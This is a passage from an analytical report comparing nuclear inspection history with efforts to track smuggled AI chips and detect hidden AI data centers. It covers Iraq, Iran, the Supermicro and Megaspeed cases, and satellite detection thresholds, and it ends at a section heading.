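Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. In January 1999 UNSCOM reported that it could not draw up a material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance (United Nations, 1999). The next inspection body, UNMOVIC, started from UNSCOM's lists of open questions.

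In public debate, open questions about Iraq's weapons came to be treated as evidence of stockpiles. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush said that Iraq had had the materials to produce more than 25,000 liters of anthrax and had not accounted for them. The figure described what Iraq could have made, but many listeners thought Iraq had that much anthrax. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in February that many banned items were unaccounted for, but warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist."

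With no inspectors in the country, other evidence had also become harder to check. Baute (2004), the head of the IAEA's Iraq office, recalls in *Timeline Iraq* that people took the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value. The best-known example came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described truck-mounted laboratories that made biological agents. The American secretary of state presented Curveball's story to the Security Council, and Curveball later admitted that he had made it up.

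Inspectors returned in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, though it wanted more time. UNMOVIC had found no sign of biological weapons work. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group then searched with full access to the country and its scientists. According to UNMOVIC's history, the group found no biological weapons, and no facilities, agents or staff from the old program that were new to inspectors. The group concluded that Iraqi leaders had lost interest in biological weapons after 1996, as sanctions continued and the equipment decayed. Soldiers found chemical shells from before 1991, many of them corroded, but no current production.

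A former member of the program told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kilograms of the missing growth medium, which Iraq had declared "lost," had gone into anthrax that Iraq made before the 1991 war and never declared. If so, the gap in the accounts came from a lie about past production, though outsiders had taken it as evidence of a current stock.

Iraq could have done more to clear itself, but Saddam Hussein later told an American interrogator that he had not wanted to look weak to Iran. By 2003 he had given up the weapons but still faced punishment for having them, which is the outcome a state likes least in Weissenberger's model.

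Baute believes that inspectors on the ground could easily have settled many of the concerns about Iraq between 1998 and 2002. He was defending his own agency, but the postwar search supports his view on the nuclear program. Inspectors were less able to prove that old stocks of chemical and biological weapons no longer existed, and more visits would not have recovered the records that Iraq had burned.

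### A drug factory and some empty tunnels

American intelligence had already raised two false alarms in the late 1990s. On August 20, 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa drug factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The main evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory, which reportedly contained EMPTA, an ingredient of VX. Officials also alleged financial links to Osama bin Laden.

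Al-Shifa was one of Sudan's main suppliers of commercial medicines, though American officials first said it made none. A chemist working for the owner's lawyers found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins, and in 1999 the US government unfroze the owner's bank accounts when he went to court. The government has never formally withdrawn the accusation.

Al-Shifa and Al Hakam both made a civilian product and were linked to a suspicious chemical or purchase. UNSCOM visited Al Hakam many times, compared Iraq's purchases with its needs and saw Iraq change its account. At Al-Shifa, the United States relied on a single soil sample and did not ask to see the factory.

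The other alarm concerned North Korea. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence analysts had been watching workers dig a huge complex into a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The analysts suspected a secret reactor or a plutonium separation plant. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. After months of bargaining that also involved food aid, it admitted an American team in May 1999.

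The team found a grid of empty, unfinished tunnels. North Korea had had nine months to remove any equipment, but it could not have changed the layout, which was unsuitable for either kind of plant. The tunnels were still empty on a second visit a year later.

While American attention was on Kumchang-ri, North Korea was acquiring centrifuge technology from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Outsiders first saw the result in November 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a finished enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site.

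### The Additional Protocol of 1997

After 1991 the IAEA had to explain why its inspectors had missed so much. Their job under the agency's agreements had been to check declared material. Experts cited in Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, say negotiators in the early 1970s left this gap because they expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants, doubted that most countries could build them, and thought no government would let inspectors roam freely.

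According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), witnesses told the US Congress in 1957 and 1958 that the new agency's inspections would probably detect a military diversion only some time after it happened.

The IAEA first began using powers it had neglected, such as environmental sampling. Handling uranium leaves microscopic particles on walls, floors and machines. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory measures the proportions of uranium-235 and uranium-238 in single particles. A particle with more than the natural share of uranium-235 shows that enriched uranium has been in the room, even if the equipment has been removed.

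In 1997 the agency's members approved the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. A state that accepts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They may also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, but a government that says it cannot provide access need only make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them in another way.

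Baute argues that with these powers the IAEA would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That seems right, because the work was done a short walk from the declared reactors. The protocol would have helped less at Tarmiya, which inspectors had no reason to visit until someone told them about it. Baker finds that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for locating undeclared sites.

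International inspectors are still useful when intelligence agencies already know about a site. A government that accuses a rival on secret evidence is hard to believe, particularly after 2003, and inspectors can go and look.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began secret work on centrifuges in 1985. The NPT allowed Iran, as a member, to enrich uranium for power stations if it reported the work, so it could offer a civilian explanation if the work was discovered. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward. It uses far less electricity than a calutron, so a centrifuge plant lacks the outsized power supply that exposed Tarmiya.

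Iran did much of its early testing at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop that it passed off as a watch factory. In about 2001 it began building a far larger plant with underground halls near Natanz, reportedly disguised as a project to fight the spread of the desert. An Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site in August 2002. Commercial satellite pictures later that year showed the halls before builders covered them with earth, and IAEA inspectors entered the site the following February.

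It is debatable whether Natanz was legally an undeclared facility at that point, because Iran's agreement with the IAEA required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and it had not brought in any. Kalaye Electric was a clearer violation, because Iran had tested centrifuges there with uranium that it had not reported. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples for months while it renovated the building. When they took samples in August 2003, they still found particles of enriched uranium.

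Iran built its second enrichment plant, Fordow, in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in a brief letter on September 21, 2009, probably because it had realized that the United States, Britain and France knew. The leaders of those three countries announced the plant's existence four days later. Iran said the project began in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of construction at the site from 2002 to 2004, and again from 2006.

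Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and its size was the best argument against a civilian purpose. With that many of Iran's early machines, the plant would have needed more than thirty years to enrich one year's fuel for a large power reactor, but only about two years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Iran replied that it wanted a backup in case someone bombed Natanz. That fear was reasonable, and Natanz was later bombed, but it does not explain why Iran had kept the plant secret.

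After 2009 Iran relied less on hidden plants. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between "hiding", building a bomb in secret, and "hedging", developing the ability to build one under cover of a legal civilian program. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was openly enriching uranium to 60 percent in plants that inspectors visited. The inspectors could measure the plants' output, but they could not determine Iran's intentions from it.

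Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in 2016. Inspectors, acting partly on tips from governments, used it to take samples at three undeclared sites and found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran could not explain the particles convincingly, and it stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

### What inspectors could see after the bombing

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, an amount that would fit into a few vehicles. It contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one weapon, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the material further.

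Inspectors then lost track of it. That autumn, Nuclear Policy 101 still listed among the open questions where all of Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges were and whether Iran would give inspectors full access to its declared sites. The United States and Israel carried out a second round of strikes from February to April 2026.

In June 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group that follows Iran's nuclear program, complained that the IAEA's latest report lacked basic information. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, had said more in interviews about where the uranium might be than the agency put in the report. The report also left out weapons-related sites that the two countries had bombed. The institute's list of places where the uranium might be buried includes a tunnel that Iran dug at Natanz in 2007, nearby Pickaxe Mountain, and Fordow.

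The evidence for Iran's missing uranium is much better than the evidence was for Iraq's missing tons. Inspectors measured Iran's stock regularly until shortly before the attack, whereas the Iraqi figures of 2003 were estimates of what might have existed twelve years earlier. The Iranian uranium almost certainly still exists, since bombs can bury or scatter it but not destroy it. Outsiders could not tell whether it lay under rubble or Iran had moved some of it.

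### How reassuring the nuclear record is

Baker reviewed nuclear inspections to find out whether states could verify an agreement on AI, partly by checking specialized chips. The overall record is better than the separate cases suggest, because no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member of the NPT. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities that ordinary IAEA inspections missed, but outsiders discovered each program, or the government abandoned it, before it produced a bomb.

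The table compares when work began with when outsiders found out. Several of the starting dates are approximate.

| Program or site | Work began | Exposed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector, unrestricted inspection |
| Iran's centrifuge program | 1985 | 2002–2003 | An exile group, then environmental samples |
| Natanz | About 2001 | 2002 | An exile group |
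| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence |
| Fordow | 2006 or earlier | 2009 | Western intelligence |

Large construction sites came to light within a few years, while the research behind them stayed secret for a decade or more. Routine inspection exposed none of the five cases. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in 2007, and the IAEA concluded only several years later that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Libya gave up its program in 2003 after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts. The good outcomes therefore resulted more from intelligence work, wars and political decisions than from inspections.

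The sample is also small. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were NPT members barred from having them. None succeeded while still a member. But if each program had a 35 percent chance of producing a bomb undetected, all seven would still fail about one time in twenty, so the record cannot rule out a chance that high.

One of the seven was North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 1992, inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but years of diplomacy failed to stop its weapons program.

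The Additional Protocol has had no known failures so far, but Baker calls it nearly untested because no country is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment or plutonium plant while applying it. Perhaps the protocol deters such attempts. A perfectly hidden program would also be missing from the record, though Baker doubts there have been many. A government that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did.

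Allison and Herzog worry that detection may not keep its advantage. They point out that it has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, as it did after Iraq, while commercial technology that could help a secret program, including AI, improves continuously. Their model starts with detection well ahead, at 50 points to 20, but these numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

The nuclear record also depends on how long it takes to make bomb material. A program that needs ten years gives defectors, exiles and satellites more time to expose it than Iraq's biological program did. Iraq chose the site for its Al Hakam plant in March 1988, was making botulinum toxin there by April 1989, and had filled bombs and missile warheads by January 1991. Foreign governments still did not know then what the plant was for.

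## AI chips diverted through commercial firms, 2022–2026

The best-documented hidden buildup of AI hardware so far is in China, where companies have bought large numbers of American-designed chips exported there without the required U.S. licenses. The Commerce Department began requiring these licenses for advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. From April to July 2025, it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules.

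Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, so smugglers need cover only until the goods arrive. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although they call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers told journalists that they bought through shell companies abroad and relabeled shipments as tea or toys.

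### Why a cloud company makes good cover

A cloud company in Singapore or Malaysia has an obvious reason to buy thousands of Nvidia chips, because it rents computing power to customers. A supplier can confirm that such a company exists and has paid, but has more difficulty confirming that the chips are still in the building six months later.

Suppliers also had little legal reason to look closely. Under American law, exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules willfully, so knowing less lowers a company's risk of prosecution. The Commerce Department can fine exporters who did not know about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to, according to Grunewald and Fist. In 2025 its export control bureau had six officers covering East, South and Southeast Asia.

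### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting an American manufacturer's servers to China. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). The defendants are Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company, Steven Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

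The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The servers went to that company through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of these ended up in China, but the only figure they give for those shipments is at least $510 million over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

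The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of these dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. They used a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers, then attached them to the dummies. An inspector could not have detected the dummies by counting boxes and reading labels, but would probably have found them by switching on a few servers at random.

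Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea establishes that he took part in a smuggling conspiracy, but not the $2.5 billion total or anyone else's guilt. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant.

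### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, comes mostly from trade records and unnamed officials. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation but had announced no charges by mid-November 2026, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

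Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's staff cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by a research group that tracks AI hardware, quotes these figures. The comparison uses the same material accounting that exposed Al Hakam, but the gap of about 50,000 chips has a possible innocent explanation, since a cloud company may store chips until its data centers are ready.

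Nvidia's explanations did not settle the matter. In November 2025, it said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A month later, it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips were in them. Nvidia had told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

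Bloomberg also found that the figure Nvidia gave US officials for Megaspeed's purchases through hardware partners was 50,000 chips too low. If Nvidia's inspectors used the same figure, they could have found every chip on their list and still missed 50,000.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in June 2025, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list the same month. Malaysian trade records nevertheless show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025.

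Some physical evidence has since turned up in Indonesia and China. In early 2026, Indonesian police acting on an FBI request found Megaspeed server racks, apparently never unpacked, but no chips. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who said investigators believed much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet.

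In November Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H100, in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72 rack, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A rack holds 72 chips, so this find is little help in locating the other missing chips.

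### Estimating the total

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, first from how many left legal channels outside China and then from how many buyers inside China acquired. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the first route, Epoch AI's researchers listed the public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. These total the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s, of which Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and reporters had found 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling (a note in the same study gives the range as 10 to 60 percent), most likely about 25 percent. They based the 25 percent figure partly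 on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent).

The estimated total depends heavily on the detection rate, as a simplified calculation shows. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all 30,000 H100e from the smaller cases reached China, they add up to about 191,000 H100e. Subtracting Epoch AI's typical 20 percent allowance for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000. Dividing this by the detection rate gives the total.

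| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled through 2025 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 H100e |
| 25% | 612,000 H100e |
| 80% | 191,000 H100e |

The same evidence therefore supports totals that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch AI's full simulation for this route gave a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the simplified figures.

A single case can also change the total substantially. At a 25 percent detection rate, the simplified estimate would fall to about 434,000 if all the missing Megaspeed chips turned out to be in warehouses, and rise to about 790,000 if they had all gone to China. The method assumes that known cases are a fair sample of unknown ones, which is risky when two firms make up nearly nine-tenths of the sample.

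Epoch AI's second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists in 2024 had counted 70 to 100 dealers. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips each, or about 118,000 chips a year. A few very large dealers could raise this total considerably. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025. After allowing for chips that buyers import without a dealer, Epoch AI's median estimate by this method was 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

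Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the first, and estimated that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

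The range is probably too narrow. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than that of either route because averaging two uncertain estimates cancels some of their errors. That makes sense if the errors are unrelated, but both routes rely on investigative journalism, and some of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence.

Earlier estimates were lower. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even a concerted effort only a 50 percent chance of smuggling more than 12,500 chips in 2024. By June 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is similar, at 169,000 chips, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI took much of its method for counting dealers from the CNAS paper.

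### Chips with no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report a much broader count by Epoch AI, which covers the world's most advanced AI chips, whoever owns them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities. But this means only that outside researchers have not identified the owners from public information. A private company or university may never publish what it bought, even though its supplier, its landlord and the tax office all know. A chip should be called hidden only if there is some sign that its owner is keeping it from people who have a right to know about it.

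A chip with a recorded owner can still be hidden. In the Supermicro case, sales records listed a company in Southeast Asia as the owner of the servers. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips to specific buildings, though most of the others are presumably in ordinary data centers that nobody is trying to conceal.

### New cases and the Senate hearing

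By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six separate chip-smuggling investigations. That month, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). Megaspeed also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. The server maker Gigabyte then said it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned chips that was later found in Shanghai (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*). Nvidia has reportedly blocked AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries (TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*).

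Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in testimony on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had long denied this, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this statement his first public acknowledgment. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

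Sun's guilty plea had already shown that smuggling occurred, and Huang's admission gave no estimate of its size. His account of what Nvidia knew was more informative. He said he learned in 2024 of the American investigation into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers. If Nvidia knew this by November 2025, its statement that month that everything was where it should be is hard to defend.

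### Traders and the Chinese state

Most of the evidence points to traders who wanted to make money. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the defendants acted to increase sales. Epoch AI lists one broker whose chips sold for about $230 million, compared with a manufacturer's price of $180 million, and another who roughly doubled the price. One buyer, a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, placed a $120 million order. These traders were hiding the chips' destination from American officials and suppliers. A state hiding a strategic program would also need to hide what the chips were for.

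Suspicions of a state role center on Alice Huang, who had a relationship with Jensen Huang. American officials believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore has investigated her and Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, and that its government has stressed that the inquiry into her is not about espionage. Even if she is an intelligence asset, that would not show that the missing chips went to a government project.

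China's policy on legal imports is weak evidence against a state drive to collect every available chip. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. China may have wanted to protect its own chipmakers, or considered the H20 not powerful enough to be worth having.

The Chinese government could still buy from the same dealers as other buyers, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and an agreement between the United States and China limit what American export investigators can do inside China. The chips' final users are therefore the least documented part of the trade.

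## Whether a large AI data center can be kept hidden

Smugglers can repack servers in unmarked boxes, but the buyer still needs somewhere to run them. A data center turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. The largest data centers are therefore very hard to hide, while one that fits in a shipping container is easy to miss. Researchers are much less certain about the sizes in between, especially when the owner is trying to hide the site.

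### What outsiders can see at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what data centers of several sizes would look like from outside, assuming about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100e. Their findings are in the last three rows of the table. The footprint in the first row is the size a developer announced for a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, a case from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

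| Size | Steady power | Footprint | Visible cooling equipment | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | About 100,000 m² | Long rows of chillers or cooling towers | Heavy industry |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | About 2,000 m² | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Much bigger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | A small or mid-size commercial building | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
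| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The biggest change comes between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have one, but only 3 percent of smaller buildings do. A row of tall towers therefore looks odd beside a building that covers less than a third of a soccer field. At 1 megawatt, the owner can use air-cooled chillers instead. These long boxes also stand on the roofs of hotels and supermarkets, so an analyst no longer has a reason to look more closely.

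A utility would notice a new 10-megawatt customer but could not tell from its electricity use alone that it was running AI. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data center uses about as much power at night as during the day, but so do cold-storage warehouses, paper mills and bitcoin mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average.

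There are also many more small candidates than large ones. The researchers Pilz and Heim, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that in 2023 the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low because it omits many Chinese sites and many that companies run for their own use.

Outsiders can detect a hidden data center more reliably by combining satellite images with power records, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusually large amount of electricity. They can photograph any country from orbit, but they need a utility's help to get meter readings.

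### The evidence for a limit at 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts and may fail below that size. Their direct evidence is a program, published by the researcher Joshua Clymer in 2025, that sorts satellite images of buildings into data centers and other things. It correctly identified every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of those four was a university cluster.

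Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also included no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

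The perfect score above 10 megawatts needs caution too. It counts only data centers, so it doesn't show how many factories and warehouses the program would wrongly flag in a nationwide search. Also, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without the usual clue of obvious cooling fans outside. Such a building probably uses well over 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in less space.

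The detection limit depends on heat, so the amount of compute that fits below it depends on how efficient the chips are. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, at 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 megawatts, or 0.84 kilowatts per H100e. At that efficiency, 10 megawatts would power about 11,800 H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Chinese site with less efficient chips that uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, so 10 megawatts would power only about 4,800 there. As chips become more efficient, more compute will fit below the limit even if satellite sensitivity stays the same.

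Whether this matters depends on what outsiders need to find. A site with 10,000 H100e has less than 1 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. But a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would use about as much power as 15 American homes and would be invisible from space.

### Sites that somebody is trying to hide

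These thresholds are for sites whose owners aren't trying to hide them. If an owner is trying, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

They reach this conclusion mainly because so little is known. They call deliberate concealment under-investigated, and nobody outside government can say what intelligence agencies would find if they used every method at once. There also seem to be enough chips for a large hidden cluster. They estimate that roughly a million remain unaccounted for after researchers' tracing efforts, and they treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Most of those chips are probably in ordinary use, however, and the estimate is not evidence that a hidden site of that size exists.

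Other detection methods are better for checking a suspected site than for finding one. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites but need permission to enter a country's airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, even from underground, but someone has to place them nearby. Intercepted communications may reveal little, because most of the data traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building.

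Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is a data center in this range that was built openly. It has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI could tell it was running from a satellite image in which the spinning fans of its cooling towers appeared as colored streaks. Cars parked outside were among the clues that another building was in use. A secret site would have no ceremony, but chips doing the same work would give off the same heat, and construction would probably also take about twenty months.

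### How Epoch AI finds data centers

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with public sources such as company announcements, news stories, other databases or social media posts. Its researchers learned from the *New York Times*, for example, of Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Once they knew the county, they searched satellite images and found a large, freshly cleared site with new buildings. They recognized the design from an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

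To tell a data center from a warehouse, the researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They also read local permits. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, which may list the number and capacity of the generators.

They then estimate the power from the cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. In other cases the model's power estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value, but the researchers adjusted the model using some of the same data, so it may be less accurate at new sites. The estimates can also be far off if the researchers misidentify the equipment. They once got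 an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its catalog of AI data centers covered 15 percent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The catalog then contained 13 of the largest sites in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By December 3 it covered 99 sites and an estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

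The original 15 percent was low mostly because the researchers started with a few very large American sites. The catalog still mainly covers the United States and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

Neither figure measures how well outsiders could find a secret site. Most of the compute missing from the catalog is probably in data centers that nobody is hiding, and most of the cataloged sites had a public clue that a secret project would try not to leave.

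### Announcements compared with photographs

Owners may also exaggerate their progress. Khazna Data Centers, which is building the Ajman site, announced on April 21, 2025, that its steel structures were complete. A satellite image taken eighteen days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists judged that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August, although Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The company first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later said the initial phase would finish in December 2026.

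The Ajman images also show how hard it is to recognize a data center early. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, a satellite image of the site showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which could have belonged to almost any building project.

The AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center in Memphis, but photographs taken from an airplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The data center's location was already well known, and someone had commissioned the flight specifically to check on it.

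The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite imagery is better for following construction at known sites than for finding new ones, since even very large data centers may look too generic. This seems to contradict Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that satellites reliably detect anything above 10 megawatts. Both can be right if they concern different tasks. A classifier can do well when given an image of a data center, but an analyst searching a country has to pick the data center out of a vast number of images of other things.

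### A covert project with 500,000 H100e

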